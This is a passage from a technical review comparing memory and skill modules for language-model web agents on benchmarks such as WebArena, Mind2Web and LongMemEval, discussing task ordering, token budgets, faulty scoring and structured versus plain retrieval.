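It's less clear that memory increases the spread in general. Over the default order and one shuffled order, ReasoningBank increased it in seven of 12 comparisons with gpt-oss-120b and five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce. Each estimate of spread rests on only three runs. But single runs were unreliable with all three models, whether or not memory increased the spread. One pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so repeating runs is affordable with a small model.

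### Easy tasks first

WebArena's tasks are numbered, and researchers usually run them in that order. Ye and colleagues found that this puts many easy tasks first. In two of the three task sequences they plotted, the memory-free agent began with a success rate of around 75%, which fell below 40% after task 150. An agent with memory can therefore start by collecting lessons from tasks it handles well. Real users don't sort their requests this way, so the researchers also ran WebArena in two random orders:

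| Memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

Without memory, the agent scored 54.8%. ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than that without shuffling, but about 4.5 points lower on average with it. The change was largest on GitLab, where ReasoningBank's score fell from 59.3% to about 46%.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so in any order 571 tasks follow at least one other task from the same template. Shuffling therefore doesn't give the agent fewer similar tasks to learn from, but it does change which lessons enter the memory early. If the agent starts with hard tasks, it may store poor advice and then apply it to easy ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. Running the tasks from hard to easy would test it more directly.

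The comparison also uses the same no-memory score for every task order. That is fair if the site is reset before each task. If changes from earlier tasks remained, such as new GitLab projects, a different order could make some tasks harder even for an agent without memory.

The loss was smaller with other models. In the first shuffled order, ReasoningBank scored 3.6 points below the memory-free agent with gpt-oss-120b and one point below it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, where it scored 56.0% and 56.4% in the two random orders, slightly above the 54.9% without memory. AWM fell to 52.4% and 52.9%.

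### Advice the browser can't carry out

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's memories to see what had gone wrong. Many contained advice to use a site's API, although the agent could only operate a browser. Others contained instructions to ask the user for confirmation, which the test environment doesn't support, so the agent could wait until it ran out of time. The model that wrote the memories had no information about these limits.

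Some bad advice came from lucky answers. One task asks whether an agent can drive from Pittsburgh Airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page failed to load, so the agent took the coordinates from the page address and calculated a straight-line distance of 21.7 km. It then multiplied the distance by 1.3, estimated the driving time and answered "yes". The benchmark checks only for the word "yes", so the agent passed and stored the method as a good fallback. The earlier this method entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it for later map tasks.

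The researchers then gave the memory writer the benchmark's scoring rules, a record of which clicks and entries had failed, and an instruction not to recommend APIs or user confirmation. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, but stayed below the memory-free score in both. Ye and colleagues say the changes closed 31% of the loss, though by their figures it is about 44% when measured from the memory-free score. A real user could supply the list of permitted actions but could rarely supply scoring rules.

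### Extra steps instead of memory

Memory also uses tokens that the agent could use to act. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compared AWM, ReasoningBank and Agent Skill Induction (ASI) with an agent that used its tokens for more steps. ASI stores Python functions that each carry out several browser actions.

They used 655 tasks on four WebArena sites: shopping, shop administration, GitLab and the Reddit-style forum. Agents with memory or skills had at most ten steps per task, and the memory-free agent had 15. A simple rule also removed duplicate text from the pages the memory-free agent read. Each cell below gives average task success over three runs, then thousands of tokens per task:

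| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, 15 steps | 44.8% / 73.6 | 32.7% / 90.2 | 42.1% / 95.5 |
| AWM | 39.3% / 99.3 | 27.0% / 88.5 | 38.0% / 115.0 |
| ASI | 41.0% / 107.3 | 29.0% / 99.8 | 40.2% / 125.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% / 82.6 | 24.6% / 81.0 | 37.0% / 101.9 |

The memory-free agent had the highest average success rate with all three models. On WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform, it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%.

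The budgets were only roughly equal. Token use varies across tasks and among the three methods, so Hajimiri and colleagues controlled the number of steps instead. With Gemini 3 Flash, the memory-free agent used 11% to 31% fewer tokens than the other two. With GPT-5.4-mini, it used 11% more than ReasoningBank and slightly more than AWM.

Writing and retrieving memories accounts for only part of the extra tokens that memory uses, because the agent also rereads the retrieved text at every step. On the shopping site with Gemini, AWM used 70.8 thousand tokens per task, while a memory-free agent with the same ten-step limit and unshortened pages used 48.0 thousand. AWM's separate calls for writing and retrieving routines accounted for only about 6.3 thousand of the 22.8 thousand extra tokens. Most of the rest probably came from routines added to the agent's prompt.

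### What the extra steps explain

Fifteen steps against ten is an uneven test of memory itself. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran the memory-free agent with ten steps and with unshortened pages. The table gives averages worked out from their Gemini 3 Flash results for the four sites, weighted by the number of tasks:

| Memory-free agent | Task success | Thousands of tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
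| 10 steps, full pages | 41.4% | 72.7 |
| 10 steps, shortened pages | 42.6% | 63.9 |
| 15 steps, full pages | 45.4% | 82.7 |
| 15 steps, shortened pages | 44.8% | 73.6 |

With full pages, five extra steps raised success by four points, which accounts for most of the 15-step agent's lead. The lead therefore means that extra steps were a better use of tokens than these memories, not that memory was harmful.

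But memory didn't raise average success at equal steps either. The plain ten-step agent scored 41.4%, compared with 41.0% for ASI and 39.3% for the other two. Stored shortcuts ought to help most under a tight step limit, since they can save the agent from exploring.

The results with Qwen are similar. When Hajimiri and colleagues gave the memory agents 15 steps on three of the sites, ASI averaged 47.4%, ReasoningBank 45.2% and AWM 44.5%. The memory-free agent also averaged 47.4% with 15 steps on those sites, although it read shortened pages.

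Memory helped in some cases. With Gemini and ten steps, ASI completed 52.8% of shop-administration tasks, compared with 48.7% for the memory-free agent. On the forum, AWM scored 47.5% and the memory-free agent 45.3%. ReasoningBank scored only 39.9% there, but its memory may not be the reason, because it used a more random sampling setting and ran in its own agent software, while the other three agents shared the same software.

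The value of extra steps also depends on the step limit. On the forum, the memory-free agent improved until about 25 steps, then levelled off. Steel.dev, a company that tracks published benchmark results, lists WebArena runs with a limit of 100 steps. With a limit that high, five more steps would probably make little difference, and the comparison would depend mainly on what the memory costs and how often it helps.

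### Lessons from misjudged runs

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Hajimiri and colleagues let a language model judge which runs had succeeded, as the original systems do, and the model was often wrong. On the shopping site with Gemini, 49.5% of the times AWM wrote a routine, it did so after a failed run. On the forum, where AWM did relatively well, the share was 10.9%. Of the shopping runs that ReasoningBank labelled successes, 52.9% were failures.

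Such errors could be part of the reason these memories did poorly, since a routine from a failed run looks just like one from a success. They can't be the whole reason, because AWM and ReasoningBank still gave no reliable gain when Ye and colleagues supplied the benchmark's own verdicts.

ASI tests each new function before storing it, but a broken function can pass because ASI counts the test as a success if the agent completes the task by ordinary clicks after the function fails. On the shopping site with GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of new functions failed immediately, and ASI approved more than half of those. Many contained element numbers from an old page. One function for requesting refunds always said that the item broke after three days.

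### Do the results apply to hierarchical memory?

Neither retest included a memory that filters by stage. A developer of a hierarchical memory could therefore argue that AWM, ReasoningBank and ASI failed because they retrieved material from the wrong stage of the task, which a stage filter prevents.

Most of the failures that the researchers describe have causes other than a memory from the wrong stage. One memory advised estimating a driving time from coordinates. That advice belongs under "get directions", so a stage filter would still return it. In another case, the agent had to list the five best-selling products of 2023. ReasoningBank supplied a lesson about handling ties, and the agent named the wrong products in fourth and fifth place. The lesson fitted the stage but distracted the agent from the report it was viewing. But these are selected examples, and neither study counted how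 often a memory came from the wrong stage.

Shen and colleagues also used repeated runs with shuffled tasks to test their stage-filtered subtask memory in coding. The agent with this memory beat the one without it on all four models, but they did not give the memory-free agent the same number of tokens.

Both retests also examined online memories, which grow during the test. A memory built beforehand doesn't depend on the order of the test tasks, and the work of building it is spread over every later use. The Hierarchical Memory Tree (HMT) built its tree beforehand on Mind2Web, so the retests provide little evidence about its gain there. On WebArena, HMT built its tree online, which exposes it to the same problems as AWM and ReasoningBank.

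The variation between runs gives a rough yardstick for its WebArena scores. From Ye and colleagues' figures by site, the total score of an agent with ReasoningBank has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs, assuming that the sites vary independently. If two memory systems both vary this much, the difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of

√(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.0 points

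Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than about 3.9 points in one comparison out of 20. HMT's 3.2-point lead over AWM is smaller than that, but its 6.6-point lead over the flat variant is larger.

A real lead over flat memory doesn't show that an agent performs better with memory than without it. In the shuffled WebArena runs, AWM and ReasoningBank scored four to six points below the memory-free agent. A tree could beat such a memory by six points and still only match the memory-free agent. Tan and colleagues' WebArena results don't include their own agent without memory, so they can't rule this out.

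STRATA's developers did include that control, and their memory raised WebArena success by 11 points to 45.6%, much more than results usually vary between runs. But Ye and colleagues' agent scored 54.8% with a small model and no memory, so STRATA may have supplied guidance that better agent software would not have needed.

The two retests show how much the software and settings matter. On the four sites they share, memory-free agents averaged about 56% with GPT-5-mini in Ye and colleagues' study, but 32.7% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini in Hajimiri and colleagues' study. A gain of a few points from memory is therefore hard to interpret unless the runs with and without memory use the same agent.

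### Current scores and faulty tasks

Published scores on the original WebArena have reached about 75%. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena* lists cotomi Act at 75.7% in May 2026, and Steel.dev ranks WebTactix first at 74.3%. The WebTactix score excludes 13 of the 812 tasks, and its 594 successes are 73.2% of the full set.

These agents may be close to the highest score that the benchmark allows. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed the 229 tasks that three agents had all failed, out of 684 outside the map site. About 134 had a wrong or ambiguous specification or a faulty scoring check. That is a fifth of the 684 tasks, so an agent that solved all the others would score around 80%. The review covered only failed tasks, so it couldn't find cases like the drive to Duquesne University, where the checker accepts a guess.

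Developers have also corrected the benchmark in different ways, which makes scores hard to compare. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes changes to 71 tasks, including one whose answer key listed 24 orders instead of the correct 21. *ActionEngine* (2026) reports 91.2% success on WebArena with a memory that maps a site's states. The agent uses this map to write a whole program before acting. A score so far above 80% suggests a different set of tasks or different scoring.

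*WebArena Verified* is a more systematic correction. It reports auditing all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions, repairing the scoring and replacing simple text matching with checks that recognise different forms of the same answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported scores on WebArena-Verified of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. Reproducing the benchmark can still be difficult. *Web$hell* (2026) tested only 789 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 couldn't be downloaded.

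Faulty scoring can do extra harm to an agent with memory, because a correct answer marked wrong can also mislead the agent on later tasks. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find how much the user spent at a shop on a certain day. It correctly answered "$0.00", but the checker required "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then stored advice to look for missing orders in other accounts and guest purchases. Both retests used the original WebArena, so the memories they tested might do better on the corrected version.

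Individual tasks still need to be examined after human checking. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviewed all 165 tasks in a smaller version of the benchmark. With 25 steps in both conditions, guide text raised an agent's corrected success from 57 tasks to 63, but the agent also failed some tasks it had completed without the guide.

Online-Mind2Web avoids some of these problems by using live websites. It has 300 tasks on 136 sites and, unlike the original Mind2Web, scores the outcome of each task. *Avenir-Web* reported 53.7% with Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, the best result for an open-source agent at the time. The next month, OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4.

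Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* notes that human reviewers and different automatic judges can give the same agent different scores. OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's standard judge, a language model, agrees with human reviewers 85.7% of the time. The judge accepts more failed runs when the record includes the agent's account of what it did, so developers must submit only the actions.

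## Structured memory compared directly with plain retrieval

A hierarchical memory can beat a flat one and still do no better than plain retrieval from the unprocessed records. Several groups published relevant tests in 2026, and the results depend on the task. Plain retrieval usually does better when an agent has to recall a fact from old conversations, but it fails when the agent has to organise facts from hundreds of messages. Results are mixed when the agent has to act, such as by booking a flight.

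### Where a hierarchy can lose information

Three operations are enough to describe a hierarchical memory. The system first extracts units from raw records, then groups them and writes a representation of each group, and finally traverses the levels to find what a query needs. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to compare twelve memory systems, with separate modules for maintaining and storing entries.

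Each operation can lose something. Suppose an agent found a morning flight to New York for $240, with luggage at extra cost:

- *Extraction*: the system stores "morning flight, $240" and drops the luggage fee.
- *Grouping and representation*: the fare goes into a group called "New York trip", whose summary mentions a hotel and a museum but no fares. The fare is in the store, but the summary gives no sign of it.
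- *Traversal*: the agent asks what the trip will cost, and the search goes to a group called "Budget" instead.

Plain retrieval avoids the first two risks, and its traversal is a single search over everything. If the search can't recover from a wrong group, the break-even condition for the Hierarchical Memory Tree's stage filter applies here too, with one more factor: e, the chance that a fact survives extraction. With a as the chance of picking the right group, r<sub>s</sub> as the recall within it and r<sub>f</sub> as the recall of a plain search, the hierarchy finds more facts only if

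e · a · r<sub>s</sub> > r<sub>f</sub>

With values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, the left side is 0.81, so three fairly reliable operations only match a plain search that finds 81% of the facts. However, this condition applies to single facts. A summary of a group of records can also answer a question that no single record answers, which is a strong argument for structure.

### Recalling facts from conversations

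*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems on questions about long histories. The questions covered facts scattered over some 50 chat sessions (LongMemEval), preferences that a user had revealed only indirectly (PersonaMem-v2), and things that kept changing, such as version numbers in a series of code edits (MINT-Eval).

For plain retrieval, the researchers cut the history into chunks of about 1,000 characters, searched them by keyword and by embedding, and had a small model rerank the results. In a second version, the main model could ask for one more search. They also changed the memory systems' retrieval limits, mostly raising them, so that nearly every system could read at least as large a share of its store as plain retrieval did.

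The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3.6-27B. The last three rows are averages, each over three systems:

| Memory | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 68.4 | 45.4 | 28.7 |
| Plain retrieval, one search | 77.6 | 46.8 | 28.6 |
| Plain retrieval, up to two searches | 81.4 | 48.7 | 33.1 |
| Flat stores | 76.5 | 48.4 | 21.3 |
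| Hierarchical stores | 70.3 | 44.6 | 22.6 |
| Graph stores | 74.1 | 44.1 | 27.9 |

The hierarchical average is low mainly because of one system, OpenViking. Without it, the hierarchical stores score about the same as the flat ones. The hierarchical stores' levels also differ from those in a web agent's memory. MemoryOS, for example, has levels for recent messages, topic summaries and lasting preferences, but none for the stages of a task.

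Across all three models and three tests, memory systems scored higher than two-search retrieval in 9 of 99 comparisons and higher than one-search retrieval in 22. The one-search comparison is fairer for systems that search only once. He and colleagues also checked the papers behind these systems and five other well-known ones. Only three of the papers included a plain-retrieval baseline, not counting HippoRAG2, which is itself a retrieval system.

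The paper's title refers to the questions that plain retrieval answers correctly and a memory system gets wrong. One cause of these errors is that memory systems lose evidence when they store it. Annotators compared 500 passages from the histories with the entries each system had made from them. MemoryOS, which archives messages directly, preserved 98.4% of the passages in full. PlugMem, a graph memory, preserved 79.6%, and Memory-R2, a flat memory trained by reinforcement learning, preserved 72.6%. In one conversation, a user mentioned that a laptop backpack had arrived on 20 January. SimpleMem recorded that the user started using it on that date, so its entry lacks the arrival date needed to work out how long delivery took.

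Evidence can also remain in memory but become hard to find. To test this, the researchers skipped the search and gave the model only the relevant evidence, either as raw passages or as memory entries. With MAGMA and LightMem, the entries worked almost as well as the raw passages and much better than the systems' own search results, which shows that the search often missed facts that were in memory. Some systems had split one message across several entries, surrounded the fact with unrelated text, or reworded it so that it matched the question less well.

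The same processing sometimes helps. One question asked how many properties a user had viewed before making an offer on a townhouse. The answer was four, but with plain retrieval the model answered one. Memory-R2 had stored each viewing as a short fact, so all of them fit into the context. But in another conversation, the user said that 500 points earned a $5 discount at a shop. Memory-R2 left out the amount, and the model answered $1.

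Keeping the original records can repair much of the damage. When the researchers searched the raw history alongside the memory and reranked the results together, SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, and MemoryOS's score on PersonaMem-v2 rose from 48.2% to 53.0%. Both scores are higher than those of two-search retrieval alone, the first by only seven questions out of 500 and the second by 4.3 points on 934 questions. The second margin suggests that the memory contributed something the raw records did not.

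### A comparison that favours hierarchies

Wu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about trees and layered stores. On LongMemEval with Qwen3.5-27B, they used an F1 score to measure word overlap between each answer and the reference. MemoryOS scored 51.5 and the tree memory MemTree 49.6, while the flat stores Mem0, MemoryBank and A-Mem scored 42.2, 38.7 and 34.9. On LoCoMo, a test on long conversations between two people, the hierarchical systems Zep and MemOS answered 80.8% and 80.0% of questions correctly, and Mem0 answered 71.6%. But MemGPT, which Wu and colleagues also classify as hierarchical, scored only 34.8 on LongMemEval and 63.9% on LoCoMo.

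The comparison on these two tests doesn't include plain retrieval, so the results don't show that hierarchies beat it. They also provide little evidence about traversal, because MemTree stores its entries in a tree but searches all the nodes as one pool. This makes it the fastest system to search, but it also means that its good scores can't come from choosing the right branch. One likely source is the summaries it writes at several levels, which a flat search can find alongside the detailed entries.

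The two studies also rank the same systems differently. On LongMemEval, A-Mem beat MemoryOS by 6.0 points in He and colleagues' tests but trailed it by 16.6 in Wu and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, while Wu and colleagues used word overlap. Wu and colleagues also retrieved ten entries from every system, although an entry can range from one sentence to a long summary. In He and colleagues' study, A-Mem's accuracy on a 100-question sample rose from 73% with five retrieved entries to 84% with 15. A difference between a flat and a hierarchical store may therefore partly reflect how much text each one returned.

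### Questions that require organised facts

Conversation benchmarks contain many questions that a good search can answer. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, built a benchmark, StructMemEval, from problems that a person would solve by taking organised notes. The agent reads a long series of messages and then has to work out family relations, track where someone lives, settle shared expenses or compare a user's preferences. The main test has 51 scenarios, each with at least 250 messages. The table shows accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

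| Memory | Changing states | Family and company trees | Shared expenses | Preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 6% |
| EMem, an improved retrieval system | 29% | 57% | 0% | 14% | 25% |
| Mem0, extracted facts | 29% | 72% | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Mem0-G, the same with a graph | 0% | 72% | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| Mem-agent, notes in text files | 84% | 98% | 16% | 37% | 59% |

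Plain retrieval reliably solved small versions of these problems, and at first did better than the memory agents. It failed once a problem needed more messages than the search returned. The search returned ten passages, and accuracy was still poor with twenty.

In one scenario, a user has neighbours Franz and Elif in Bali and Marie in Montreal, then moves from Bali to Montreal. A search for "neighbour" can return all three, because each has been a neighbour. A note that lists neighbours by city shows that only Marie is a current neighbour. But Mem-agent, which lets the model create and edit its own files, didn't always choose that layout. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it kept a separate file for each neighbour and changed only the user's location after the move, so it still counted all three as current neighbours. When Shutova and colleagues told it how to arrange its notes, it listed the neighbours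 by city and answered correctly.

Such hints improved accuracy on most kinds of problem. Accuracy also varied widely between models. With the same file memory and no hints, average accuracy was 50% with Claude Sonnet 5, 35% with GPT-5.5 and 27% with Claude Opus 4.7, each in a single run. An agent whose memory can hold a structure therefore may not build a useful one.

The shared expenses were hard for every system because one wrong entry usually makes the final settlement wrong. Agents skipped payments, invented them or entered them twice. One agent recorded a single €18 payment twice, first as "drinks" and then as "beers at the pub". An agent that handles each message correctly 99% of the time has a 5% chance of an error-free ledger after 300 messages.

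This is strong evidence that some problems need organised memory, but the researchers chose problems that are nearly impossible without it, so the benchmark doesn't show how common such problems are. Its main comparison also lacks an agent that reads the whole history, even though that history might fit into a current model's context window. The agent only answers questions, whereas someone booking a trip might need a similar ledger of fares and luggage fees but would also need the agent to find the fares and complete the booking.

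### Using past runs to act

He and colleagues also compared experience memories on six sets of tasks in which the agent acts or writes code. Here, plain retrieval means giving the agent the complete trajectories of the two earlier tasks with the most similar descriptions. They compared it with four other memories:

- ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons.
- Mem<sup>p</sup>, which stores step-by-step workflows.
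- G-Memory, a graph with three levels for general insights, tasks and trajectories.
- Skill-Pro, from which the agent picks a skill to follow at each step.

All the agents used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The table shows step success for Mind2Web, the average task score for WebShop and the percentage of tasks completed for the rest:

| Tasks | No memory | Plain retrieval | ReasoningBank | Mem<sup>p</sup> | G-Memory | Skill-Pro |
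|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (websites) | 48.5 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 45.9 | 38.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 52.2 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 47.0 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 16.9 | 21.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 12.5 | 22.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 61.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 |

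Memory rarely helped on the two web benchmarks. On Mind2Web, ReasoningBank raised step success by 1.4 points, but the other four memories lowered it. Plain retrieval of complete trajectories lowered it by 3.2 points and G-Memory, which is hierarchical, by 1.5. G-Memory did less harm, but the agent did better with no memory than with either. On WebShop, all five memories lowered the score.

On ALFWorld, by contrast, plain retrieval raised the number of completed tasks from 70 to 98 out of 134, and G-Memory, which adds a hierarchy, completed just one more. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so an earlier run often shows nearly the whole procedure.

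G-Memory matched or beat plain retrieval on every benchmark except BigCodeBench. Its largest lead was nine points on τ²-Bench, but that test has only 100 tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about six points. These results suggest that this hierarchy may have a small advantage over plain retrieval. They don't test a stage filter, because G-Memory organises its levels by how general the information is.

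Skill-Pro comes closer to filtering by stage, since its skills have conditions for when to start and stop. It scored lower than the agent without memory on all six benchmarks. On ALFWorld, it also used 1.2 million tokens per task, including its share of the tokens used to build the memory, compared with 76,000 without memory. A model this small may be poor at choosing the right skill, so Skill-Pro could do better with a larger one.

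The small backbone also limits the other conclusions. A weak model has more to learn from a worked example than a strong one, but it may also write worse lessons. Stronger agents gained little from ReasoningBank in the repeated and budget-matched web tests.

### Stored rules that pass on their mistakes

Past trajectories can help an agent even if the rules drawn from them do not. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares stored trajectories with stored rules and summaries. It describes how a bad rule can return after being deleted, a problem it calls error reproduction. Suppose an agent finds a cheap flight at the top of a list and stores the rule "choose the first result". It follows the rule on later bookings and stores those trajectories. If the system deletes the rule but then draws new lessons from the trajectories, it may learn the same rule again.

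Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. The system looks up as many as ten similar earlier tasks and compares how well different ways of using memory worked on them.
2. It chooses one of four ways. It can show the agent the raw trajectories, or have the model write action patterns, a plan or warnings based on them.
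3. It retrieves about five suitable trajectories and, if needed, has the model write the guidance.
4. The agent attempts the task.
5. The system stores the new trajectory and its outcome, then discards the guidance.

The choice in step 2 usually goes to the way m with the highest value of

U(m) = r(m) + 0.5 √(ln N / n<sub>m</sub>)

Here r(m) is the average reward for that way on the N similar tasks, weighted toward the closest and most recent ones, and n<sub>m</sub> is how many times the agent used it on those tasks. A success earns a reward of 1, or 0.95 if the guidance took an extra model call. The second term is larger for ways the agent has rarely tried. For example, with ten similar tasks, a way used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38.

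Wang and colleagues gave each memory ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then froze it and tested the agent on new tasks. They used three backbone models and ran each test three times. The table shows success rates averaged over the models:

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Stored trajectories | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Stored rules | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
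| Both | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Fresh guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% |

Stored rules did worse than stored trajectories in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Fresh guidance scored higher than every other method, including four agents from earlier work, in seven of the nine. Stored rules still beat no memory on average on all three benchmarks, so the paper's title overstates their harm.

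In a more direct test, the researchers kept the guidance for reuse instead of discarding it. With Llama-4-Scout, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell by only 3.3 and 6.7 points. This supports writing new guidance for each task, but it doesn't prove that the agent relearned its errors, because guidance written for one task could cause the same drop if the agent retrieved it for another.

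The direct evidence for error reproduction is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule if the success rate on tasks where the agent retrieved it was at least five points lower than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But a rule may be flagged because it applies to a difficult type of task, and later rules for the same type may be flagged for the same reason. The researchers therefore describe the result as an association.

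On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules before storing them raised the rule memory's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. In a separate test on 30 AppWorld tasks, correct rules raised the success rate from 23% to 40%, while deliberately wrong ones lowered it only to 20%.

### Lessons arranged in a concept tree

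In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) found that short lessons worked better than raw trajectories on WebShop and SWE-bench, but slightly worse in maths. This seems to contradict the WebShop results above, but they wrote their lessons once, from a fixed set of runs, so a mistaken lesson could not affect the runs behind later lessons. The difference in results fits the idea of error reproduction, though the two studies also used different models and kinds of lesson.

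The model then writes a short description of each lesson's topic, problem and technique, and a clustering method arranges the lessons in a tree by grouping similar descriptions. For WebShop, this sorted 1,135 records into eight broad topics and 44 smaller groups. For each new task, the system pools the lessons from the closest groups, and the model picks the most useful ones.

The agent performed better with the tree than with a flat similarity search over the same lessons. But only the tree version had a model choose among the candidates, so the gain could come from that selection. A flat search that returned a long list for the model to choose from would be a better comparison.

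Shen, Zha and colleagues attribute the gain to variety. A similarity search can return several lessons that give almost the same advice, while the tree draws on several groups. They scored each set of retrieved lessons by

Q = relevance + λ · diversity

where relevance is the average similarity between the lessons and the task, and diversity is higher when the lessons are less similar to each other. The score predicted the benefit of the lessons best at a λ of about 0.6. Even then, the correlation was only 0.25, so the score explains about 6% of the variation in benefit.

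Removing near-duplicates can also make a flat store more varied. When the researchers kept only one representative lesson from each cluster, a moderately reduced flat memory did better than the full one. The Hierarchical Memory Tree might benefit from the same step, since its published algorithm can store many copies of one stage.

The concept tree groups lessons by subject, which on WebShop mostly means the type of product. In the memory of an agent that books travel, advice on searching for flights and advice on paying for them could end up in the same group. The tree could help the agent find varied advice about flights, but it wouldn't keep the payment advice out of the context while the agent was still choosing a flight.
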